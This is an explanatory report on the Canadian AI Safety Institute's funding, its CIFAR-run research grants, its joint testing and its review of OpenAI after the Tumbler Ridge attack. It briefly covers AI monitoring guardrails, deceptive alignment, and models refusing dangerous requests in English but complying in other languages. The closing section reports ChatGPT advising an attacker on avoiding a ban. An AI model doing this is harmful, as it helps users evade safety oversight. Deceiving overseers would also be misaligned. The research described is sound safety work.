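# The Canadian AI Safety Institute: funding, research through CIFAR, and the shared acronym CAISI

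## What the institute is, what it is paid and what it is meant to do

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is a federal office that pays for and coordinates research into the risks of advanced AI systems. It is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million to spend over five years, and in June 2026 promised it another C$50 million. Officials shorten the name to CAISI, and a US government body has used the same initials since June 2025.

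An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and failures. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. The case for having one is that nobody fully understands what these systems can do, and their abilities keep changing, so a government without its own technical expertise has to rely on what the developers tell it. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says on its web page that its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments are "well positioned to understand and act on the risks".

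Responsibility for acting on the risks lies mostly outside the institute. According to the Government of Canada's launch release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute and its partners would assess risks, test systems and develop guidance. The release gives it no power to license or block a model or to fine a developer. In 2024 ministers expected rules to come from a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, alongside a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage generative AI. The code had 46 signatories by June 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. The briefing's list of laws that already apply to AI includes examples from privacy, copyright, criminal and food and drug law, but not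 the proposed act.

### From Bletchley to Montréal

The institute grew out of two international summits. At the first, hosted by the United Kingdom in November 2023, Canada signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of the most advanced AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) summarises those risks as misuse in disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and the development of bioweapons, along with the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable systems aligned with the objectives people set for them.

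Money followed in April 2024, when the government put C$50 million for a safety institute into that year's federal budget. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, ties the sum directly to the Bletchley commitments. It was a small part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada later itemised:

| Budget 2024 item | Amount | Share of package |
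|---|---|---|
| Computing power and infrastructure | C$2 billion | 83% |
| AI start-ups and adoption, through regional development agencies | C$200 million | 8% |
| Help for small and medium-sized businesses, through the National Research Council | C$100 million | 4% |
| Support for workers whom AI affects, over four years | C$50 million | 2% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, over five years | C$50 million | 2% |

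For every dollar that went to the safety institute, then, forty went to computing capacity.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a month after the budget, leaders announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), with Canada as a founding member. Canada had budgeted for an institute but did not yet have one. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it in Montréal on 12 November 2024, eight days before the Network's first meeting, which was held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The timing suggests that the government used the meeting as a deadline, though officials have not given that as the reason for the date.

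Early official lists of the Network's members vary a little, but by late 2025 ISED counted ten: Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Members share findings and run joint projects, which gives an institute with a modest budget access to work it could not afford alone. Officials also hope the Network will contribute to internationally recognised safety standards.

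### Who does the work

The institute's office, inside ISED, oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and deals with foreign counterparts. The research runs in two streams, and most of it takes place outside that office.

In one research stream, researchers propose the projects. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation outside government, runs this stream as the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR (the CIFAR programme). ISED pays for it through a contribution agreement, a contract under which the government funds an outside body for an agreed purpose. Canadian and international experts can take part. A Research Council guides the programme. According to Brooks, its members are researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the National Research Council and the national AI institutes, with three further seats for members at large. The programme used the *International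 Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a global review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a roadmap for its first priorities.

In the other stream, the government chooses the projects and the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal laboratory organisation, carries them out under a memorandum of understanding with ISED. The examples in the launch release were cybersecurity and projects involving other countries' safety institutes, and Brooks adds national security. The institute's web page also lists joint testing with foreign counterparts under this stream, so the Canadian government's own evaluations of AI models would fall under this stream rather than the university grants.

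The founding documents name three other bodies as partners: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These are Canada's "national AI institutes", research centres that the government set up under its 2017 AI strategy, and they are separate from the safety institute. They do all kinds of AI research and help turn it into businesses. They supply researchers to the safety institute and sit on its Research Council. ISED also takes outside advice on the safety institute's research priorities from a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, attached to the federal Advisory Council on AI.

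It is harder to establish who runs the institute. Its web page gives a general contact address but no director's name, and the launch release named only the minister and the heads of partner organisations. At least one secondary website has said that Elissa Strome was appointed to run it, but official material does not support this. Strome spoke at the launch as executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, and CIFAR still listed Strome as holding a position there in January 2026. The claim most likely comes from confusing the institute with the CIFAR programme, which has a nearly identical name.

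### The C$50 million from 2024

The original commitment of C$50 million averages C$10 million a year. Brooks puts the federal contribution to the CIFAR programme at C$27 million. That is 54% of the total if the money comes out of the C$50 million, which seems likely because the government describes the CIFAR stream as part of the institute.

The other C$23 million has to cover the ISED office, the NRC projects and the international work. The launch release, CIFAR's announcement and the briefing notes that ISED prepared in 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not give a breakdown. If both parts run for the full five years, CIFAR receives about C$5.4 million a year on average and everything else shares about C$4.6 million. Without a breakdown, an outsider can work out roughly what Canada spends on university research into AI safety, but not how much of the C$4.6 million goes to the government's own testing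 of AI systems rather than to salaries and travel to meetings.

Officials called the C$50 million an "initial" budget from the start, which left room for more.

### The C$50 million from 2026

On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, "AI for All", which commits the government to investing a further C$50 million to expand the institute's capabilities. The commitment is a single bullet point in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, under the heading of protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy.

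The strategy's C$50 million is almost certainly new money rather than a repeat of the 2024 commitment for the same amount. In their briefing of 8 June 2026, officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed the C$50 million from Budget 2024 and, separately, an "additional" C$50 million under the strategy. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, also counts it among the top-ups to existing programmes. The two commitments therefore total C$100 million.

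The institute's C$50 million is still about 2% of the C$2.3 billion that Riehl reports for the strategy. Riehl also lists much larger top-ups of C$500 million for regional AI adoption and C$700 million to help businesses pay for computing power.

Neither the strategy nor the June briefing gives a period for the institute's new money. The Prime Minister of Canada presented the strategy as a five-year programme, and if the money follows that schedule, it adds C$10 million a year. That would double the institute's average annual funding until about 2029, when the 2024 money should run out. The missing period could be an oversight, or officials may not have settled the schedule. The strategy does give periods for some other items, such as C$50 million "over five years" to modernise the federal Job Bank. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the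 document as "light on timelines and details". Year-by-year schedules usually appear in a federal budget, so the place to look for one is Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November.

The June documents do not allot any of the new money to CIFAR either. One stated purpose of the money is to "advance technical research", but both CIFAR and the NRC do technical research, so this does not show who will receive it. Applying the old 54% to the new sum would be guesswork. CIFAR does gain from the strategy in another way, because the government plans to expand the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which fund leading researchers, from 130 people to nearly 200. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists the extra chairs, the safety institute's C$50 million and C$130 million for commercialising research as separate items.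 The chairs cover AI research in general, so they should not count as safety spending.

It is also not entirely clear whether the C$50 million is for the institute alone. The strategy lists the institute's funding, work on AI transparency such as watermarking, and a new certification scheme for trustworthy AI products as three separate actions. In the June briefing, officials mentioned all three in one sentence, which could mean that the C$50 million pays for all of them. The strategy is the primary document, and its layout suggests that the money is only for the institute. If the money does cover all three, the institute would have less than C$50 million for its own work.

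### What the government wants for the money

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists three research priorities for the institute in 2025–26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the real world, and developing new techniques for making them safer. According to the note, work on all three had begun within the year.

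These are broader than the plans of a year earlier. In November 2024 officials described the institute's research areas as risk assessment, evaluation frameworks and the "ethical governance of synthetic content" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video). The 2025 version of the passage replaced synthetic content with technical ways of reducing risk and the design of safer systems. The institute still works on synthetic content, since Canada and Australia jointly lead the Network's research on it. But the description moved from managing what AI produces towards changing how AI systems behave, a harder scientific problem that suits a programme built around university researchers.

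Under the 2026 strategy, the new money is for tracking emerging AI risks, advancing technical research and conducting "transparent evaluations" of AI models. Research was already the institute's main work, and the plan at launch included testing systems. The government has added ongoing monitoring for new risks and a promise to be open about the tests. The openness seems to matter most politically, since of the three purposes, the Prime Minister's release mentioned only evaluations.

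The strategy and the Prime Minister's release both use the word "transparent" for the evaluations, but officials wrote "transparency evaluations" in their briefing four days after the strategy's launch. A transparent evaluation is one whose methods and results the public can see, while a transparency evaluation would measure how open a developer is about its model, which is a much narrower exercise. "Transparent" is the safer reading because it appears in both the strategy and the release. It is also more demanding, because it commits the institute to publishing what it finds.

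When the government launched the institute in November 2024, it justified it by naming three harms that people can do to others with AI: disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. Of these, disinformation has the clearest counterpart in the institute's present remit. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's web page now lists synthetic content first among the risks it covers, although the examples are impersonation and fraud, not political propaganda. The page also lists systems that may be dangerous in themselves or may "hinder human oversight". The launch release did not include such systems in its list of harms, but the ministerial briefing of the same month had already raised the problem of aligning AI systems with human objectives.

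Election interference has moved furthest from the institute. The 2026 strategy makes the government as a whole responsible for protecting elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference, in a different part of the chapter from the institute's funding. Cybersecurity is less clearly separate from the institute. The launch release used it as the example of a government priority for the NRC to work on, but the strategy's promise to work with leading AI companies against cyber and national security threats is a separate action, and the government has not said which department or agency will carry it out.

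## How CIFAR has spent the research money

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had awarded about C$4.4 million of the C$27 million the government promised it for AI safety research. The money went to 24 projects on subjects ranging from forged evidence in court to the statistics of very rare AI failures. CIFAR has published a description of each project's plans, but so far hardly anything about findings.

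### Who decides

Two professors lead the CIFAR programme. Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Catherine Régis, of the Université de Montréal and Mila, is a legal scholar who works on AI regulation and human rights. They chair the Research Council, which meets monthly "to set priorities and make funding decisions" (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*), but CIFAR's programme page describes the Council's role as giving advice and guidance. CIFAR holds the agreement with the government, so presumably it has the final say formally, while the Council makes the decisions in practice.

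The Council had two co-directors and nine other members when CIFAR announced it in February 2025. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists the nine as two from each of the three national AI institutes and one each from CIFAR, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. Including the co-directors, eight of the eleven belonged to institutes whose researchers apply for the research money.

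Some overlap between the Council and the researchers CIFAR funds is hard to avoid in such a small research community, but it creates conflicts of interest. Sheila McIlraith, a Council member, won one of the first ten grants. Another member, Mathias Lécuyer, is now on CIFAR's team list for *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*, one of the two largest projects, though he was not in the line-up CIFAR first announced. CIFAR may well make members step aside when the Council discusses their own work, but it did not mention such a rule in its October 2025 call for proposals.

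Under CIFAR's call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the Council and outside experts score each proposal. Potential societal impact counts for 35% of the marks, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' record and the feasibility of the plan for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. Applicants must also explain how their project addresses the institute's priority research areas, but fit with those areas is not scored separately. Winners must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing.

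CIFAR regularly calls the programme independent, even though Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) pays for it. The entry for the agreement in ISED's *Grants and Contributions* lists the results the department expects, including new knowledge, trained researchers and "AI Safety knowledge resources" for policy makers, but it does not specify any projects. The government therefore sets the purpose and the budget, and researchers pick the projects. The Council that CIFAR announced included no ISED officials, although it did include Joel Martin of the NRC, a federal body. The programme still depends on the government for its survival, because the agreement ends on 31 March 2029 and CIFAR would need the government to renew it.

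### The awards

CIFAR has made four rounds of awards:

| Announced | Type of award | Projects | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 | C$1.0 million | One year |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$1.4 million | Two years |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | Up to C$1.0 million | One year, perhaps two |
| March 2026 | Sociotechnical Catalyst projects | 8 | Just over C$1.0 million | Up to two years |
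| **Total** | | **24** | **About C$4.4 million** | |

Catalyst grants are small awards for new ideas. The first ten were worth C$100,000 each, and each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, as Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Solution Networks are larger teams that build something for people to use, and each of the two received C$700,000. The March 2026 round funded sociotechnical research, which studies how AI systems and the people and institutions around them affect each other. CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects in that round but chose eight.

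The first two rounds add up to the C$2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports for 2025. Davidson writes that CIFAR "deployed" this money, but the networks started in November 2025 and run for two years, so they can hardly have spent most of their C$1.4 million by December. The article also presents two other projects from 2025, a Mila studio that develops safeguards for companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models. The ten grants and two networks account for all twelve projects and all C$2.4 million in CIFAR's count, so the money for the Mila and Vector work must have come from another part of the C$27 million or from outside it.

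In July 2025 the Canadian institute signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, and in February 2026 CIFAR announced a C$1 million commitment to the Alignment Project, a UK-led fund. These are almost certainly the same C$1 million. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes the Canadian institute as contributing up to C$1 million "through CIFAR" for Canadian researchers, and the fund's four February awards went to Canadian researchers.

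Those four awards account for C$660,000 of the C$1 million so far. Each is worth C$165,000 for one year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), and CIFAR may extend them for a second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring their cost to C$1.32 million, so the commitment covers a second year for only two of them. If only the first year of these awards is counted, the total for all four rounds falls to about C$4.1 million. That total may be lower still, because the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal body that funds research in developing countries, pays for part of one Solution Network. CIFAR has not published the IDRC's share.

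On the higher figure, CIFAR had awarded about a sixth of its C$27 million by late March 2026, almost a third of the way through the agreement's term. To award the rest by March 2029, it would need to give out about C$7.5 million a year, more than twice its rate so far. Some of the C$27 million presumably pays for staff and meetings, so the grants need not reach the full sum. A slow start is also normal for a programme that first had to recruit a Council. Still, as of June 2026, CIFAR's list of Catalyst grants showed no awards after the March round.

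### Disinformation, evidence and persuasion

The two Solution Networks together account for almost a third of the money. Brooks (2025) describes both in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. One, led by Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman, is designing a free tool to help courts identify fake images and videos, as well as legal filings that contain chatbot fabrications. Grossman wants the tool to detect when its results are uncertain, because a wrong result given with high confidence could send someone to prison. The team would be pleased with a tool that gets 50 to 70% of the way to ruling out synthetic content. Such a tool would help a court decide which evidence needs expert review but would be far too weak to settle whether a disputed video is real.

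The other network, which the IDRC co-funds, works on Nigerian Pidgin English, a language with more than 140 million speakers. AI models trained mostly on standard English often mistake ordinary Pidgin for abuse, so platforms that use them may censor the speaker. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, Blessing Ogbuokiri and their colleagues plan to build the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, with people in Nigeria helping to evaluate the data and models. Ogbuokiri expects the work to help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other non-standard varieties of English.

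CIPHER, one of the first ten Catalyst projects, is a tool for detecting foreign interference in domestic politics. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining an AI system that handles several kinds of media with human experts' judgment. Civil society organisations around the world would use the tool to find and counter disinformation campaigns.

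The experts matter because most of the posts a detector flags could be false alarms. If one post in a thousand belonged to a foreign campaign, and a detector caught 90% of those posts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, then out of 100,000 posts it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. Only about one flagged post in twelve would be part of a campaign. These numbers are invented, and CIFAR has not published real ones for CIPHER, which Davidson still described as under development in January 2026. Civil society groups would need to know its false alarm rate before relying on it, because falsely accusing someone of working for a foreign government can do serious harm.

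Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are studying whether chatbots become more persuasive as people get used to them. Earlier experiments showed that one conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe, but many people now talk to the same chatbot repeatedly. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, outlines their multi-wave experiment on a nationally representative sample of voters. It compares people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once, and tests whether a chatbot persuades more when it draws on what the person said before.

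It is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of personalisation. One way is to compare three groups: people who have one conversation, several conversations without personalisation, or several with it. The gap between the last two groups would measure the effect of personalisation. The gap between the first two is harder to interpret, because people who have more conversations also hear more arguments, and that alone could change their minds. People also drop out between waves, and if those who dislike the chatbot leave first, it will look more persuasive than it is. CIFAR's summary does not give the number of groups, waves or participants. It also reports no results, but the project was only due to start by the end of March 2026, so it would be early for any.

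### Keeping AI systems under control

Yoshua Bengio's Catalyst project is about the reasons behind what language models write. A model can give a convincing explanation of its answer that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Bengio's approach is to treat the explanation as a hidden, or latent, variable and infer it from the text. If *x* is the text and *z* a possible explanation, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the explanation:

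p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

An explanation therefore scores highly if it is plausible in itself and would make the text likely. Computing p(x) is difficult because it is a sum over every possible explanation, and there are far too many to go through.

The project gets around this with generative flow networks, which build an object step by step, such as a sentence word by word. Training adjusts the network until its probability of producing each object is proportional to that object's score. If the score is p(x | z) p(z), the network can sample explanations without calculating p(x), and one with twice the score of another comes up twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the best-scoring explanation. That could be dangerous in a safety monitor, because the most likely explanation of an AI agent's behaviour may be innocent while a harmful one is only slightly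 less likely.

This is the standard form of the method, and CIFAR has not published the details of Bengio's version. CIFAR does say the practical aim is a "monitoring guardrail" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

McIlraith's project, which also concerns agents, would turn existing written rules, such as those in a staff training manual, into "Desired Behavior Specifications", formal rules that a computer can apply and a person can read. For example, if a manual requires a manager's approval for every payment, the formal rule would be "no payment until approval", and a program could check an agent's record of actions against it. Developers could use such rules to test an agent before deploying it, or to penalise violations during training. However, the rules can only be as good as the manual, and manuals leave out a great deal that employees take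 for granted.

Both grants were for one year from June 2025. In June 2026, CIFAR's list still described Bengio's and McIlraith's work in the future tense and reported no results for either.

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals. Recipients also get computing resources and expert support, which may be valuable to university researchers who cannot afford to run large experiments.

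Of the four Canadian awards, Bei Jiang's at the University of Alberta addresses the most basic problem in testing AI models, which is that some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure, and a popular chatbot could still fail many times a day at that rate. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. One common technique is to test mostly under conditions where failures are more likely, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

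Linglong Kong, also at the University of Alberta, is studying whether developers can train bad behaviour out of a model after its release or need more fundamental safeguards. At the University of Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together, and Yonatan Kahn is generating artificial physics data to study how models learn. CIFAR has announced plans for all four projects but no findings.

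### Present harms and long-term risks

Since the launch, people have disagreed about whether the programme should concentrate on harms that AI already causes or on the dangers of much more capable systems. Within a month, Matthew da Mota and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024) that the institute should focus mainly on global catastrophes, such as people losing control of advanced AI or misusing it. They reasoned that countries can only deal with these risks together, and that working on them would give Canada a say in the most important discussions.

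Two months later the co-directors gave a different order of priority. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk, the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival, for later. The near-term risks Lowey lists include deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and discrimination. CIFAR's programme page commits the programme to working on "both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems", which is compatible with this order because Lowey describes only where the programme would focus "initially". Régis also argued for working on safety now because people will not adopt AI unless they think it is safe.

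The awards show what the programme has done in practice. Sorting the 24 projects by the main subject of CIFAR's descriptions gives this picture, with the March 2026 money divided equally among its eight projects and the Alignment Project counted at C$1 million:

| Main subject | Projects | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, persuasion, bias and privacy | 10 | C$2.3 million | 53% |
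| Reliability, security and oversight of AI in use | 6 | C$0.7 million | 15% |
| Alignment and control of AI systems | 8 | C$1.4 million | 32% |

The alignment group consists of Bengio's and McIlraith's projects, the four Alignment Project awards and two studies of how AI systems can reflect people's differing values. The middle group ranges from automated attacks that expose a model's weaknesses to safety systems for self-driving chemistry laboratories. Some projects fit more than one group, and a title doesn't always show where a project belongs. Michael Inzlicht's project has "deceptive alignment" in its title, which usually means that an AI system behaves well in training while hiding other goals. But Inzlicht is studying whether chatbots that seem caring win too much trust from patients, so his project belongs with persuasion.

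A stricter count would include only the projects that deal directly with AI agents or models misbehaving: Bengio's, McIlraith's, Jin's, Kong's and Jiang's. These five account for about C$950,000, or just over a fifth of the money. Long-term risk has therefore received a minor share, most of which came late. In 2025, only three of the twelve projects were about alignment and control, and they received C$300,000 of the C$2.4 million. The big increase came with the Alignment Project, which the UK institute designed and leads. Canada chose to join it, but CIFAR's own rounds have stayed close to the order of priorities that the co-directors announced.

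CIFAR came closer to meeting a second request from Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, for research on AI governance by social scientists, humanities scholars and lawyers. It reserved its March 2026 round for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars, including legal scholars, and invited proposals on international oversight of the most advanced AI and on lessons from nuclear governance. None of the eight winning projects is mainly about either topic, and four are about misinformation, political persuasion or misplaced trust in chatbots. CIFAR has not published the rejected proposals, so the topics researchers chose to propose may explain the gap as much as the Council's preferences do.

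None of the 24 descriptions is about catastrophic misuse, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, though the chemistry project comes close to covering biological weapons. Some research on these risks may suit the NRC better than a university, particularly if it involves classified information.

In September 2026 the federal government invested C$150 million outside the CIFAR programme in LawZero, Bengio's AI safety non-profit in Montréal, which is trying to build a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Germany is adding €100 million, and *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) puts the total at about C$300 million. Canada's contribution alone is more than five times the CIFAR programme's whole budget and 1,500 times Bengio's Catalyst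 grant. Anyone who judges Canada's attention to long-term risk only by CIFAR's grants will now badly underestimate it.

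## What the institute has tested and assessed itself

The institute does its own testing mainly with the NRC and safety institutes abroad. By late 2025 it had begun 13 projects with the NRC and joined other countries in testing AI models. In spring 2026 the government asked it to examine how OpenAI handles users who may be dangerous. The institute has published some joint test results, a research agenda and advice for evaluators, but it does not appear to have published its assessment of OpenAI.

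### Projects with the National Research Council

In its 2025 briefing note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) says the subjects of the 13 projects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. The note does not give the projects' titles, budgets or results.

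Some of this work is close to what CIFAR funds at universities, including a tool that detects fake evidence in court and safety systems for self-driving chemistry laboratories, a kind of robotic automation. It would make sense for NRC engineers to test what the university teams build, but the note contains no mention of them doing so.

The projects are probably small. Even if the NRC received all of the C$23 million left in the original budget after CIFAR's share, 13 projects would average less than C$1.8 million each over five years. The real average is likely well below that, because the money also has to pay for the institute's office and its international work.

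Outsiders cannot easily find out what the projects have produced. In July 2026 the "findings and best practices" section of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's web page contained only a blog post about how to report evaluations. NRC scientists may well have published results in journals or at conferences, but the institute's page does not direct readers to them.

### Joint tests with other countries

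At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the institute and its partners published results from joint tests of models and an inventory of tools for assessing risk. The institute was then three months old, so its partners probably did much of the work. It has since hosted a meeting of the Network in Vancouver, where members decided on priorities, governance and joint work.

Canada's clearest contribution to testing is to a set of multilingual evaluations that Singapore and the United Kingdom lead for the Network. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists Canada's contributions as Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which many immigrant families in Canada speak at home. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in another language.

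In a typical multilingual safety test, researchers write prompts in English, translate them, give each version to the same model and compare how often it responds safely. A poor translation can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one, which makes the model look better or worse than it is. If a second AI model scores the answers, it may score those in Telugu inaccurately. Fluent speakers therefore have to check both the translations and the scores, and Canada is well placed to find them because it has large immigrant communities.

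The number of prompts matters too. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Telugu. If researchers used *n* separate prompts in each language, the margin of error on the gap, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/n + 0.90 × 0.10/n)

In this hypothetical example, testing 200 prompts in each language gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, as large as the gap, so the difference could be chance. With 2,000 prompts, the margin falls to about 1.6 points, and the researchers could be confident that the model is less safe in Telugu. The ISED note shows that Canada took part in the real exercise, but it does not name the models or give the number of prompts or the findings.

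The institute's first blog post, "What information should AI evaluators share?", published on 8 July 2026, covers details like these. It offers best practices for reporting evaluations so that people can understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. The post came a month after the government promised money for "transparent evaluations", and outsiders can use it as a standard for judging the evaluations the institute publishes.

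Canada and Australia, whose industry departments have a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, lead the Network's work on synthetic content. In July 2025 the institute published the Network's research agenda on the subject, which sets out what scientists should study and is a step before testing. Canada also works on deepfake detection with the NRC and on fake evidence through CIFAR, so synthetic content is the area where the institute's activities come closest to forming a single programme.

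### Access to companies

Anyone can test a chatbot that is already on the market by typing in prompts, but testing a model before its release, or looking at how a company monitors its users, requires the company's help. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that when the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before release.

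Other countries' experience showed that voluntary access can be unreliable. Eight major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but Hemmadi wrote a year later that the institute had struggled to get access. The US institute reached an understanding with the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Large developers also wanted the institutes to work together so that their models would not need a separate test in every country. This cooperation gives a small institute a way to get access to models, but it could also leave Canada relying on tests that its larger partners design.

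Canada's first announced agreement of its own was with Cohere, a Toronto-based developer. A briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes it as a memorandum of understanding, in the context of working with industry on safety research and testing. The briefing does not state whether the institute can see Cohere's models before release or publish what it finds. The government has a memorandum with Cohere about buying its products, and the briefing does not make clear whether this is the same document.

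Before the launch, Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi that testing takes start-ups time and money, so they would be more likely to take part if the institute tested for things their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. She also wanted governments to recognise one another's assessments. These requests are reasonable for a company that sells to businesses, but customers have less reason to pay for tests of dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may find those tests harder to arrange.

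In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. A senator asked Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, whether Canada would get access. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Solomon replied that the government and the institute were in "very productive conversations" with Anthropic. He would not say whether Canada had access.

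### The OpenAI assessment

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Solomon summoned OpenAI staff to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, the company's vice-president of global policy sent the government a letter explaining the decision.

O'Leary (2026) wrote in the letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for alerting the police. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user need not mention a target, a method and a time. It would report the same account under the new criteria. The attacker had also opened a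 second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

Setting a threshold like this is difficult because there are so many conversations. Solomon told the Senate that companies like OpenAI deal with 2.5 billion messages a day. If an automated system flagged one message in a million, staff would have 2,500 to review every day. A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more dangerous people, but would also send the police more private conversations of people who were never going to hurt anyone. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold is right, an assessor would need its written criteria and a sample of past cases, including those it decided not to report.

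In March, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Solomon announced that the company would write a report on its new systems for finding high-risk users and people who return after a ban. He said he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise his office, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. He also said Altman had agreed to apply the new criteria to older cases and pass any that met them to the police. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm that agreement to BetaKit, so it is an obvious thing for the institute to check.

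Accounts of the institute's task have varied. The Canadian Press' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) describes the task as examining OpenAI's "model", while Solomon has mostly talked about the company's safety "protocols". Testing the model would show how ChatGPT answers a user who talks about violence, whereas reviewing the protocols would show what OpenAI does about that user afterwards.

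On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised. Four days later he told senators that the institute would report back to him so the government could decide how best to regulate. By 30 April he had corrected the claim about access, telling reporters that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", which included negotiations over sensitive information about algorithms. Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate".

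The institute does not appear to have published a report on OpenAI since then. It may have given one to Solomon privately, because he told the Senate only that it would report to him. The public does not know how much access the institute got or what it concluded. The government went ahead with legislation on chatbots in June, six weeks after Solomon said it needed to see OpenAI's information first. He may have received enough of it by then, or the government may have decided not to wait.

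Most of what the public has learned about the attacker's conversations came from Mark Follman, a journalist at the US magazine *Mother Jones*, who reported on large parts of the chat history in September 2026. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) recounts Follman's finding that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to avoid another ban. The "report" in that headline is Follman's article, not the institute's assessment.

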